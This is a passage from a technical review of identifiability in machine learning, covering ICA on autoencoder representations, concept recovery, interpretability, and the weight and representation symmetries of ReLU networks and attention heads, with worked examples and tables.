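where δ is now the larger of the two distortion limits, Δ is the diameter of the latent space and c depends on the number of dimensions. The square root is 0.14 when δ is 1 per cent and 0.46 when δ is 10 per cent, so the guarantee is useful only if the generator hardly distorts distances at all.

Even simple images can violate this. Nelson and colleagues consider pictures of a white square on a black background. Moving the square sideways changes the same number of pixels per step wherever it is, so position alone causes no distortion. But moving a larger square changes more pixels per step. If the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest, 1 + δ is 2 and the square root is 1.7. The theorem still applies, but its bound gives almost no information unless c is small.

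Nelson and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the distortion limits are hard to test. They cite evidence that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances, which makes the limit on the decoder plausible, but the limit on the true generator remains an assumption about the world.

Their statistical result is less demanding because it requires only that all optimal runs compute the same outputs, which need not match the inputs. In a test on handwritten digits, pairs of autoencoders agreed more closely when their decoders distorted distances less, even though the reconstructions were imperfect. Between separately trained language and image models, ICA removed 25 to 59 per cent as much of the discrepancy as the best-fitting rotation did. In practice, then, representations agree only partly, even after allowing for differences in order and sign.

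### Tests with known factors

Testing structural recovery requires data with known factors, so Nelson and colleagues used four image datasets. Shapes3D, Falcor3D and Isaac3D contain computer-generated scenes, and MPI3D contains photographs of a robotics set-up. The researchers trained ordinary autoencoders, varying only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and then applied ICA to the latent vectors. They compared their results with those Hsu and colleagues (2023) had reported for three methods with penalties designed to produce disentangled representations.

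The scores range from 0 to 1. Modularity measures how close each latent coordinate comes to encoding only one factor. Explicitness measures how much information about the factors the coordinates capture. Compactness measures how close each factor comes to affecting only one coordinate. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
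| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder and ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The improvement over the plain autoencoder is large and comes only from a change of axes. The lead over the specialized methods is less secure because it comes mostly from Shapes3D, where the method's modularity was 0.79 and the best specialized method's was 0.61. The method tied with β-VAE on Falcor3D and led by 0.01 on Isaac3D, with a standard error of 0.17. On MPI3D, the only dataset of photographs, ICA raised the autoencoder's modularity only from 0.42 to 0.44, below β-TCVAE's 0.51.

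A fuller set of results includes QLAE, an autoencoder that restricts each latent coordinate to a small set of values. Its modularity averaged 0.76 and was higher than that of the autoencoder with ICA on all four datasets.

The low compactness limits how a coordinate can be interpreted. High modularity would let a researcher say that a coordinate responds only to an object's size. The researcher also needs compactness to call it the size coordinate, meaning that changing it alone changes the size fully. In this experiment, the model had twice as many latent coordinates as factors, so each factor could spread over more than one coordinate.

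All of these scores are best cases, because the researchers used the true factors to choose among the trained models. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable way to choose without them, and this experiment does not provide one. Someone with only unlabelled data could therefore train the same autoencoders but could not reliably pick the best ones.

### Cell images and a random rotation

The other application uses OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Some of the cells have had a gene altered with CRISPR. The images also differ for technical reasons, such as the microscope or the batch, and researchers want to separate these differences from the biological ones.

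Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered from unaltered cells, and tested them on plates of cells not used for training. They gave the classifiers the original representation, a whitened one, a whitened one with the axes that ICA found, and a whitened one with randomly rotated axes. The accuracy measure in the table is the probability that a classifier ranks an altered cell above an unaltered one, averaged here over the study's six genes. Concentration is the proportion by which a classifier does better with the most important quarter of the coordinates than with the rest.

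| Representation | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Whitened | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Whitened, ICA axes | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Whitened, random axes | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The random rotation is a good control because it preserves all the information in the whitened representation and keeps the coordinates uncorrelated, so only the choice of axes can explain the difference. The classifiers are sensitive to that choice because they are built from decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time. ICA beat the random rotation for all six genes, by 0.02 to 0.04. Its advantage over whitening alone was smaller, between 0.004 and 0.025.

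Nelson and colleagues conclude that ICA separates biological from technical variation. Their results show that information about the altered genes becomes more concentrated and transfers better to new plates. But they did not measure how much information about the plate remains in the important coordinates, so the evidence for separation is indirect. They also had no known biological variables to compare with the coordinates, so a biologist who wanted to name a coordinate would have to find out separately what it responds to.

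### Claims that need more than the coordinates

The premise that a claim is true in every allowed fit holds for some claims but not others, as the two-laboratory comparisons showed. It fails for some claims even when every fit has exactly the same coordinates, because the coordinates and their distribution do not determine whether those claims are true.

Even when a model identifies the latent variables, the causal direction between them can remain unknown. Suppose that a model perfectly recovers two correlated biological processes, z₁ and z₂. Their joint distribution can be written as p(z₁)p(z₂|z₁), which fits z₁ affecting z₂, or as p(z₂)p(z₁|z₂), which fits the reverse. Without further assumptions, the distribution is not enough to distinguish the two cases. Moran and Aragam therefore treat identifying the latent variables and identifying the causal graph as separate problems. Data from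 interventions can help identify the graph.

*Beyond the Black Box* appeals to Xi and Bloem-Reddy's task-based test to argue that component-wise identifiability is strong enough for its purposes. Control by adding a fixed amount to a coordinate fails that test, but other kinds of control can pass it. For example, if each variable is known up to an increasing function, setting it to its 90th percentile has the same effect in every fit.

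### Coordinates that people can understand

Moran and Aragam ask whether anyone can interpret a recovered factor at all, and whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. An identifiable generator helps with the first question because it shows which observed variables the factor affects. If a factor raises the activity of a group of genes that share a function, a biologist can name the factor after that function. The second question has no formal answer because what counts as meaningful depends on the context. Even "size" can refer to the size of a physical object, a file or a population.

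Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, call a representation interpretable if a machine and a specific person can use it to communicate. They require the machine's representation to align with the person's concepts, and illustrate this with a game about transferring names from one to the other. The same explanation may therefore be interpretable to a doctor, who knows what "intraepithelial" means, but unintelligible to a patient.

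They compare alignment with disentanglement, which they define through interventions. A coordinate is disentangled if, when one particular factor is held fixed, changing all the others does not affect the coordinate. This differs from statistical independence. In a collection of pictures where most round objects are red, shape and colour are correlated, but someone could repaint an object without changing its shape. Theorem 3 would not cover these pictures because it requires independent factors.

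Marconato and colleagues argue that disentanglement is necessary for alignment but not sufficient. Suppose a disentangled coordinate depends only on temperature and takes the values 3, 1 and 2 at 10, 20 and 30 degrees. A person who labelled it "temperature" would mistake warming from 10 to 20 degrees for cooling. A coordinate that never changes also counts as disentangled under the definition, even though it carries no information.

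Marconato and colleagues warn that training the coordinates on labels that people provide does not prevent concept leakage, in which information about one concept gets into the coordinate for another. For example, a network might give every bird with a crest a value above 0.5 on its crest coordinate, but use values near 0.6 for small birds and 0.9 for large ones. The coordinate would then encode size as well, but checking its accuracy against the crest labels would not reveal this, because it would still predict them perfectly.

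People's concepts may also differ from the independent factors that identifiability theorems recover. In the rectangle example, a user who thinks in terms of area gains little from perfectly recovering width and height, although the user could calculate area from them. The fifth premise can therefore be false even when all the others are true.

### Recovering chosen concepts

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only the concepts that people want. They assume that the observations have some latent representation, x = f(z), but do not claim that z generated them. A basic concept is a direction a in latent space, and its value for an observation is the dot product t = a·z. If the concept is redness, a larger t might mean a deeper red.

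The data consist of an ordinary collection and several filtered ones. If someone selects pictures in which the redness is about b, and the noise in their judgement is Gaussian with variance σ², the latent vectors of the selected pictures have the density

p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(b − t)²/(2σ²)).

Comparing two such selections, at b₁ and b₂, removes the unknown density p(z):

log [p_b₂(z)/p_b₁(z)] = t(b₂ − b₁)/σ² + constant.

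As in the iVAE, equally good fits must give the same value of this ratio for each observation. They therefore give the same value of the concept, up to its scale and zero point, no matter how nonlinear f is.

Under mild assumptions, Rajendran and colleagues need n + 2 environments to identify n concepts. They report that most earlier guarantees need about as many environments as there are latent dimensions. Identifying five concepts in a thousand-dimensional latent space would take seven environments instead of about a thousand. But their theorem guarantees nothing about directions outside the span of the chosen concepts.

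This approach largely avoids the premise that a real variable generated the data, and it addresses understanding by letting people choose the concepts. The result then depends heavily on how people select the pictures, because the calculation assumes that a picture's chance of selection depends on redness alone. If the people who choose red objects mostly choose cars, the ratio also depends on whether the picture shows a car, and the recovered direction mixes redness with the presence of a car. The approach also assumes that the concept corresponds to a linear direction in some suitable latent space, which Rajendran and colleagues justify by citing the many experiments that have found such directions in trained networks.

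They also apply their ideas to steering language models towards truthful answers. For this, they assume the model already represents truth linearly, and they replace the usual steering vector with a matrix. This improved on the original method in experiments they describe as preliminary. Better answers are evidence that the intervention is useful, but they don't show that the model has a single variable for truth.

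### Factors of the world and features of a network

So far, "latent variable" has meant something that produced the data. Interpretability researchers often claim instead that a trained network uses a certain feature to compute its output. Producing the data and being used by the network are separate properties, and a variable can have either one without the other.

In the example from the beginning, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. A network trained to predict whether x₁ is positive needs only the sum s₁ + s₂. A hidden unit that holds this sum represents the sources poorly because it mixes them, but it is the feature the network uses. Separating it into s₁ and s₂ would recover the sources but describe the network's computation less accurately. Conversely, a hidden layer might carry a copy of x₂ that has no effect on the output. A linear probe could then read s₂ from the layer perfectly, even though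 the network uses s₂ only as part of the sum.

Some networks connect the two kinds of claim by design. In the concept-based models that Marconato and colleagues discuss, the network first computes a set of concepts, then makes its prediction from them alone. If those concepts align with a person's, an explanation in terms of them also describes what the network does. Other methods translate a finished network's activations into concepts. A person may understand these concepts even if the network doesn't use them, a risk that Moran and Aragam also raise.

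A researcher can test whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature inside the network and observing the output. This test requires no assumption about how the data arose, but the researcher must decide what else to hold fixed. For example, the network above would respond to an increase in a hidden value for s₁ if s₂ were held fixed, but not if s₁ + s₂ were held fixed.

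## Why fixing the function does not fix the weights

A network's weights determine the function it computes, but many other settings of the weights compute the same function. So even when the data determine the generator exactly, as in a strongly identifiable model, they may not determine its weights. How much the weights can vary without changing the function depends on the activation function and the architecture, and for ReLU networks this is only partly understood.

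### The realization map and its trivial symmetries

The realization map takes a network's weights θ to the function f_θ that the network computes, with the number of layers and units held fixed. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, study when one can invert this map. As a small example, take a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

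f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, x)

We can swap the two units, along with all their weights, because the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum. We can also replace 3·max(0, 2x − 1) with 1.5·max(0, 4x − 2). Doubling the unit's incoming weight and bias doubles its value, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the change.

| Network | Incoming weights | Biases | Outgoing weights | Output at x = 2 |
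|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | 3, −1 | 7 |
| Units swapped | 1, 2 | 0, −1 | −1, 3 | 7 |
| First unit rescaled | 4, 1 | −2, 0 | 1.5, −1 | 7 |

Both changes preserve a ReLU network's function whatever its weights, so they are trivial symmetries. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, and each unit can have any positive scaling factor. Negative factors do not work, because max(0, −u) is not −max(0, u). Grillo and Montúfar call a setting of the weights identifiable if every other setting that computes the same function differs from it only by trivial symmetries.

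Other components have different trivial symmetries, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey.

| Component | Change that leaves the function the same |
|---|---|
| Any layer whose units share one activation function | Reorder the units |
| ReLU unit | Multiply the incoming weights and bias by c > 0 and divide the outgoing weights by c |
| Tanh unit | Flip the signs of the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights |
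| Two linear layers in a row | Apply any invertible matrix after the first layer and undo it in the second |
| Batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's values over a batch of examples | Multiply the incoming weights by c > 0 |

Recovering weights up to trivial symmetries is therefore a much weaker result for linear layers than for tanh layers.

### Hidden symmetries

Some ReLU networks allow changes that others do not. For any number u,

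max(0, u) − max(0, −u) = u.

Two units with opposite incoming weights can therefore add up to a linear function, and many other pairs produce the same one. For example, the network

max(0, x − c) − max(0, c − x) + c

computes the function x for every value of c. Changing c is not a trivial symmetry, because reordering and rescaling cannot move the point at which a unit switches on. This is a hidden symmetry, a function-preserving change that works only for particular weights. Almost any small change to the four incoming and outgoing weights would stop the two bends from cancelling, and the symmetry would disappear.

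Another hidden symmetry reverses the side on which units are active. Since max(0, −u) = max(0, u) − u, reversing one unit changes the function by a linear term, but the terms from several units can cancel. With two inputs and three hidden units,

max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) = max(0, −x₁) + max(0, −x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂),

because x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ add up to zero. At the input (1, 2), the left side is 1 + 2 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 0 + 3. Both networks bend along the same three lines, so even someone who knew where every bend was could not decide between them. Grillo and Montúfar credit Ramakrishnan (2026) with an example that shows the same kind of ambiguity.

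### Reordering hidden units and rotating latent variables

In a generative model, the observer has only the distribution of the data, and this adds a second source of ambiguity. Suppose that the latent variables z₁ and z₂ have a standard Gaussian prior and that the generator is a network with two tanh units:

x₁ = 3·tanh(z₁), x₂ = tanh(z₂)

Swapping the hidden units changes the weights. So does rotating the latent plane by 45 degrees, as in factor analysis, and absorbing the rotation in the first weight matrix. If W₁ is that matrix and R is the rotation, the new latent vector is u = Rz and the new matrix is W₁R⁻¹. The hidden units then receive W₁R⁻¹u = W₁z, as before.

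| | Original | Hidden units swapped | Latent variables rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight matrix | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | [[0.71, 0.71], [−0.71, 0.71]] |
| Second weight matrix | [[3, 0], [0, 1]] | [[0, 3], [1, 0]] | [[3, 0], [0, 1]] |
| Output for the latent vector (1, 0) | (2.28, 0) | (2.28, 0) | (1.83, −0.61) |
| Latent vector for the observation (2.28, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
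| Distribution of the data | | Same | Same |

Swapping the units changes neither the function nor the latent variables, so it doesn't affect the data's distribution, whatever the prior. The rotation changes the function, and the data keep the same distribution only because the prior is a standard Gaussian.

This explains Xi and Bloem-Reddy's remark that when a neural network computes the generator, the network's weights may not be identifiable even if the model is. Even a strongly identifiable model, which rules out the rotation, cannot rule out the swap, because the weights before and after the swap give the same generator.

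The data may fix the latent variables, the weights, both or neither. In the table, the weights count as fixed if the data determine them up to the order and scale of the hidden units. All the models have a standard Gaussian prior and no noise.

| Model | Latent variables fixed? | Weights fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| x = Fz, where F is square and triangular with positive diagonal entries | Yes | Yes |
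| The same model, with two linear layers computing F = W₂W₁ | Yes | No |
| x = w·max(z, −z), with one positive weight w | No | Yes |
| Factor analysis, x = Fz with no restriction on F | No | No |

In the model with the single weight w, the spread of the data determines w, but an observation of 2w could come from z = 2 or z = −2. The weights can be known while the latent vectors remain ambiguous only if the generator f is not injective. If f is injective, the weights determine f and its inverse, and the inverse gives the latent vector for every observation.

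### Activation functions and linear independence

For some activation functions, the function does determine the weights up to trivial symmetries. Suppose two networks with one hidden layer and an activation function σ compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives an equation of the form

a₁σ(u₁) + a₂σ(u₂) + … + constant = 0,

where each u is a unit's weighted input plus its bias. If the functions σ(u₁), σ(u₂) and so on are linearly independent of one another and of constants, the equation can hold only if every coefficient is zero. Every unit in one network must then cancel against an identical unit in the other.

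For tanh, the only exceptions are units with no incoming weights, which are constant, and units with equal or opposite inputs, which are multiples of each other. A smaller network could compute the same function without these redundant units. Sussmann (1992) gave conditions under which minimal networks with S-shaped activation functions have unique weights. Fefferman (1994) gave conditions under which a tanh network's function determines both its architecture and its weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) summarizes these results as leaving only the order of the units and their signs undetermined.

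ReLU fails this test badly. Each opposite pair of units gives a linear function, and there are many linear relations among linear functions.

Polynomial activation functions can fail it too if their degree is low. With squares,

(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = (√2·x₁)² + (√2·x₂)²,

so two networks with different hidden units compute the same function. A theorem by Newman and Slater excludes such coincidences for high powers. Given k polynomials, none of them zero or a multiple of another, their r-th powers are linearly independent if r > k(k − 2). There are four polynomials in the example, so any power above 8 would be enough.

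In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) conjecture that for almost every polynomial σ of sufficiently high degree, σ(p₁), …, σ(p_k) are linearly independent whenever p₁, …, p_k are distinct, nonconstant polynomials. Proving a version of this conjecture would settle identifiability for deep networks without biases that use such a σ as their activation function.

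Kohn and colleagues prove the conjecture for two polynomials, and for any number of polynomials if the required degree of σ may grow with the degrees of the polynomials inside it. This is enough for networks with one hidden layer, where the polynomials inside σ are linear. In deeper networks, their degree increases with every layer, so the proof covers only networks whose activation functions also increase in degree from layer to layer. They also give particular activation functions for which the result holds at any depth. For deep networks that use one typical polynomial as the activation function in every layer, they cite an earlier result that only finitely many weight settings produce a typical function, but identifying those settings still depends on the conjecture.

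### Reading weights from the bends of a ReLU network

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and the points where its slope changes give partial information about its weights. For example, the unit 3·max(0, 2x − 1) changes the slope by 6 at x = ½, and anyone who can evaluate the function can find both numbers. The 6 is the product of the incoming weight, 2, and the outgoing weight, 3, and rescaling the unit changes these weights but not their product. The slope change also does not determine which side the unit is active on, because 3·max(0, 1 − 2x) changes the slope by the same amount at the same point.

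With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on along a straight line. For example, let h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), whose lines are the axes, and consider the second-layer unit max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). Its boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1 where x₁ is negative and the vertical line x₁ = 1 where x₂ is negative, joined by a diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The boundary bends where it crosses the first-layer lines, but those lines stay straight, so the bends show which unit comes first.

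Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this geometry to reconstruct the weights of deep ReLU networks. Their method works only if the boundaries of units in neighbouring layers cross and the bends are visible in the output. If the second-layer unit above were the only one in its layer, the output would be constant wherever h₁ + h₂ is below 1, so the first-layer lines would be invisible there.

Grillo and Montúfar point out that this reconstruction establishes uniqueness only among networks that meet the same geometric conditions. Other weights that violate these conditions might still compute the same function.

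Phuong and Lampert (2020) compared a larger set of weights, for networks whose layers never get wider and that have at least two units in the input and every hidden layer. They found an open set of weights that are unique among all generic weights, meaning weights that avoid certain exact coincidences. The opposite pairs and the three reversed units depend on such coincidences. Almost all weights are generic, but the result left open whether weights with these coincidences could compute the same functions.

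### Identifiable weights in most architectures

The main theorem of Grillo and Montúfar removes both limitations. Every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of identifiable weights. For any weights in this set, the only other settings, generic or not, that compute the same function are those that trivial symmetries produce. The layers can get wider or narrower in any order.

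The proof first constructs a suitable network one layer at a time. Within a chosen region of the input space, the boundaries of the first-layer units are nearly parallel and do not meet, and each second-layer boundary crosses all of them. The construction continues inside a smaller region where the layers so far act linearly. For every input in the original region, each layer has at least one active unit, so no later layer hides the bends of an earlier one. Small changes to the weights preserve these properties, so the construction gives an open set of networks.

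The next step uses the reconstruction by Rolnick and Kording. Grillo and Montúfar show that the function alone determines whether the required crossings and visible bends exist. So if one generic setting of the weights has them, every other generic setting that computes the same function has them too, and the reconstruction applies to all of them. The reconstruction does not determine which side of its bend each unit in the last hidden layer is active on. Reversing some of those units would add linear terms that cancel only by coincidence, and generic weights rule out that coincidence.

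The remaining step is to exclude non-generic weights. These form a lower-dimensional set, so the functions they compute also form a set of lower dimension than the functions of the constructed networks. Removing the functions common to both sets leaves an open set of weights that are identifiable without restriction.

The theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, the number of independent ways the function can change when the weights change slightly. For any finite set of inputs, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights form a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which those outputs, taken together, can move. The functional dimension is the largest rank over all choices of weights and inputs.

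Each hidden ReLU unit has one scaling factor that never affects the function. The functional dimension therefore cannot exceed the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, and Grillo and Montúfar prove that it equals this difference. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has

- 6 incoming weights and 3 biases in the hidden layer,
- 3 outgoing weights and 1 output bias, which makes 13 weights in total, and
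- 3 scaling factors, so its functional dimension is 13 − 3 = 10.

Reordering does not lower the dimension, because it gives separate copies of a network and not a continuous family.

Deng and colleagues measure the variety of functions a network can compute by counting how many functions are needed to approximate all of them to within ε, when the weights lie in a bounded range. For the network above, this count grows like ε⁻¹⁰, so halving the error multiplies it by about 1,000. Counting all 13 weights would suggest a factor of about 8,000. The six possible orders of the hidden units also divide the count by 6.

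### Minimal networks that are not identifiable

Some failures of identifiability come from units the network doesn't need. Suppose a second-layer unit has negative incoming weights and a negative bias. Its inputs come from ReLU units, so they are never negative, and the unit never switches on. We can change its incoming weights slightly, or its outgoing weights by any amount, without affecting the function. Removing the unit would give a smaller network with the same function.

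A network is minimal if no network with fewer units in some of its layers computes the same function. Every identifiable ReLU network is minimal, since an unnecessary unit would allow some weights to change without changing the function. Grillo and Montúfar show that some minimal ReLU networks are not identifiable.

Their construction uses two units in the last hidden layer that are always active. Suppose the previous layer has two ReLU units with values h₁ and h₂, and let

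p = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1, q = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1.

Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, p and q are always positive, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Suppose p contributes to one output and q to another. We can replace the unit p with

p′ = p + 0.1q = 2.1h₁ + 1.2h₂ + 1.1

and recover the same contribution as p′ − 0.1q. The function is unchanged, although the new weights are not a rescaled or reordered version of the old ones.

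More generally, any invertible 2 × 2 matrix can mix p and q as long as both stay positive. Rescaling the two units accounts for two of the matrix's four entries, and the other two give a continuous family of hidden symmetries. These symmetries remain after small changes to all the weights, unlike those that depend on exact coincidences.

A small example shows why such a network can be minimal. A network with two inputs, hidden layers of two and four units, and two outputs has 28 weights and 6 hidden units, so its functional dimension is 22. When two of the hidden units are always active, the extra symmetries remove two dimensions, so the functions these networks compute form a set of dimension 20. Removing a hidden unit leaves an architecture with a functional dimension of at most 18, so the smaller architectures cannot compute most of these functions. The general theorem requires at least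 two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer, including the inputs and outputs, and at least four in the last hidden layer.

Such architectures contain an open set of identifiable weights and an open set of weights that are minimal but not identifiable. An open set contains a small neighbourhood of each of its points, but it can still be a small part of the whole space, as the interval between 0 and 0.001 is on the number line. Weights drawn at random from Gaussian distributions would have a positive probability of landing in each set. The "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures, and they list as an open question what share of weights is identifiable. Even knowing this share would not tell us whether a particular trained network is identifiable, because training could favour one kind of network over the other.

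Identifiability is simpler with a single hidden layer. Almost all weights are identifiable because they give each unit its own visible boundary and exclude the cancellations that would allow units to reverse. Identifiability is also simpler for polynomial networks, according to Grillo and Montúfar, because if one generic setting of the weights is identifiable, all generic settings are.

Deng and colleagues study quasianalytic maps, a class of very smooth maps, from the whole weight space to itself. They prove that if such a map preserves the function of every ReLU network of a given architecture, it only rescales and reorders hidden units. The theorem doesn't rule out hidden symmetries, because these need not preserve the function of every network. Mixing p and q, for example, preserves the function only while both units stay active, so it doesn't extend to a symmetry of the whole weight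 space.

All these results assume that we know the function at every input. With a finite dataset, more settings of the weights give the same outputs on the data. For instance, if every input in the data is above ½, the unit 3·max(0, 2x − 1) is always active and therefore linear, so the data don't show where it bends. Grillo and Montúfar leave identifiability from finite data to future work.

### The symmetries of attention

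Transformers have much larger trivial symmetries than fully connected ReLU networks. Their attention heads combine information from different tokens. A head multiplies one token's representation h by a matrix Q to get a query, and another token's representation h′ by a matrix K to get a key. The dot product of the query and the key is a score that helps determine how much information passes between the two tokens.

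As Zhao and colleagues show, any invertible matrix A can go between queries and keys. If we replace Q with AQ and K with (A⁻¹)ᵀK, the score becomes

(AQh)·((A⁻¹)ᵀKh′) = (Qh)·(Kh′).

For example, a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) have a score of 3 + 2 = 5. With A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the query becomes (3, 2) and the key becomes (3, −2), and the score is still 9 − 4 = 5. The function depends on the two matrices only through the product QᵀK, which is the same for every choice of A.

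If queries and keys have 64 entries, A has 4,096 entries that we can vary continuously, compared with only 64 scaling factors for a layer of 64 ReLU units. Each head has its own A, and we can also reorder the heads. The matrices that produce a head's output allow similar changes. One extracts a vector from each token, and another transforms the weighted average of these vectors. Because both steps are linear, we can insert another invertible matrix and its inverse between them.

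Some language models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. These models allow fewer changes because A must commute with the rotations. Grillo and Montúfar write that researchers have only started to classify the symmetries of full transformers. Kohn and colleagues cite identifiability results for polynomial networks with single-head attention, which are much simpler than a language model.

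## Networks that compute the same function with different hidden features

The weights leading into a hidden unit determine its value for every input. So if a network's function fixes its weights up to reordering and rescaling, it fixes the hidden units to the same degree. For example, the network

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, x)

has one unit that switches on above ½ and another that switches on above 0. Every ReLU network with two hidden units that computes f has the same pair, apart from order and scale, so it is safe to say which inputs activate each unit. Claims about angles are not safe. The hidden vectors for x = 1 and x = 0.5 are (1, 1) and (0, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.71, but multiplying the first unit by 10 lowers the cosine to 0.10. Tanh units allow only reordering and changes of sign, which preserve angles too.

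Hidden symmetries undermine this favourable case. The network

max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

computes the same function if we reverse the side on which each unit is active, but at the input (1, 2) the hidden vectors before and after are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which are at right angles. A unit in one network is active only where its counterpart in the other is not. Trained networks also tend to have more units than they need, and their training data constrain the function only on some inputs. Both facts add to the ambiguity.

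### Reshaping a linear hidden layer

As noted earlier, a network with two linear layers allows any invertible matrix A between them:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁).

This turns every hidden vector h into Ah, which can completely change which inputs look similar.

Suppose two numbers describe each of three items: (2, 1) for a robin, (2, −1) for a canary and (−1, 2) for an oak. A network has to score how much each item resembles an animal, and the correct score is the first number. The table shows three networks that compute this score exactly. Applying A = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] to the hidden layer of Network 1 gives Network 2.

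| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Canary | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Oak | (−1, 2) | (3, 2) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Output | h₁ | h₁ − 2h₂ | 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ |
| Cosine, robin and canary | 0.6 | −0.24 | 1 |
| Cosine, robin and oak | 0 | 0.94 | −1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 3 | 11 | 2 |

In Network 2, the first unit is active for the robin and the oak but not for the canary, and the robin's hidden vector points in nearly the same direction as the oak's. A researcher might conclude that the network groups robins with oaks, although it gives robins and canaries the same score.

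*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every solution that minimizes the squared error in such networks. These solutions can differ by more than an invertible matrix. The hidden layer may also carry information that the task doesn't need, such as the second number in the example. Network 2 mixes this number into its first unit and subtracts it again in its output layer. Network 3 drops it, which no invertible matrix could do to Network 1. If the data never vary in some direction, the first layer's weights for that direction can take any values without affecting the fit.

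To show how much hidden features can vary while the function stays the same, Braun and colleagues trained networks to place items in a hierarchy of categories. They then chose an optimal solution in which the items' hidden vectors traced the outline of an elephant. The similarities between the vectors were highly structured but did not reflect the hierarchy. Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden layer and compute different functions from it.

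Choosing the solution with the smallest weights removes most of this freedom. Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection. The dot products between the items' hidden vectors are therefore unique and depend only on the training data. Network 3, which is such a solution, gives the robin and the canary the same hidden vector and the oak an opposite one, matching the scores. But rotating its hidden layer gives another solution with equally small weights. The whole signal could be in the first unit or split between the two, so the units still have no fixed meaning.

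They find a similar result for noise. Networks that resist random errors in their weights must have hidden layers that reflect the task, whereas resistance to noisy inputs and good performance on new data do not require this. A short calculation suggests why errors in the weights matter. If every weight gets an independent error of small variance σ², the expected squared change in the output is about

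σ²(‖h‖² + ‖W₂‖²‖x‖²).

For the robin, this is 10σ² in Network 1, 42σ² in Network 2 and 9σ² in Network 3. Large hidden values that later cancel make the output fragile.

### Extra units in ReLU networks

A ReLU network cannot undo an arbitrary matrix in its hidden layer, but extra units can also change its hidden features without changing its output. The function max(0, x) needs only one hidden unit, which gives the inputs −1 and −2 the same value, 0. If we add a unit 3·max(0, −x) with an outgoing weight of 0, the output stays the same, but the hidden vectors for −1 and −2 become (0, 3) and (0, 6). A linear probe could then read how negative the input is, even though the network doesn't use this information.

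Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) analyse networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They show that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units, or by reversing these steps. An added unit may have no outgoing weight, as above, or several added units may cancel one another in the output.

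They measure the effect on the matrix of dot products between the hidden vectors of different inputs. Each entry of this matrix is a sum over units, and a unit with value v(x) on input x contributes v(x)v(x′) to the entry for x and x′. Adding a unit adds a term, while duplicating a unit or scaling up its values gives its term more weight. In a wide enough network, irrelevant terms can therefore dominate the matrix.

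Neuroscientists often compare a network with a brain by correlating two such matrices, one from the network's hidden layer and one from recorded neural activity. Theiss and colleagues prove that widening a ReLU network without changing its function expands the range of correlations it can reach, up to limits that do not depend on the function. If the inputs have at least as many dimensions as the comparison has inputs, the limits are usually −1 and 1. With ten images, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation with any reference matrix arbitrarily close to either limit. A high correlation with brain activity is therefore not enough to show that a network computes what the brain does.

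Training may not produce these constructions, but it can still lead to different hidden features, even in networks without extra units. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with just two hidden units on XOR, the task of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. From different random starting weights, gradient descent reached six kinds of solution in two families. The families computed different functions that both solved the task, and their matrices of dot products were nearly uncorrelated.

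Minimizing the squared weights helps here as well. When the function can be computed without irrelevant units, the network of a given width with the smallest squared weights has none, and each remaining term counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Under a further condition, which all six XOR solutions satisfy, the dot products are unique for each function and do not change with width. The result is stronger than in the linear case because ReLU units do not allow arbitrary rotations. A feature can still be represented by one unit or by several scaled copies of that unit.

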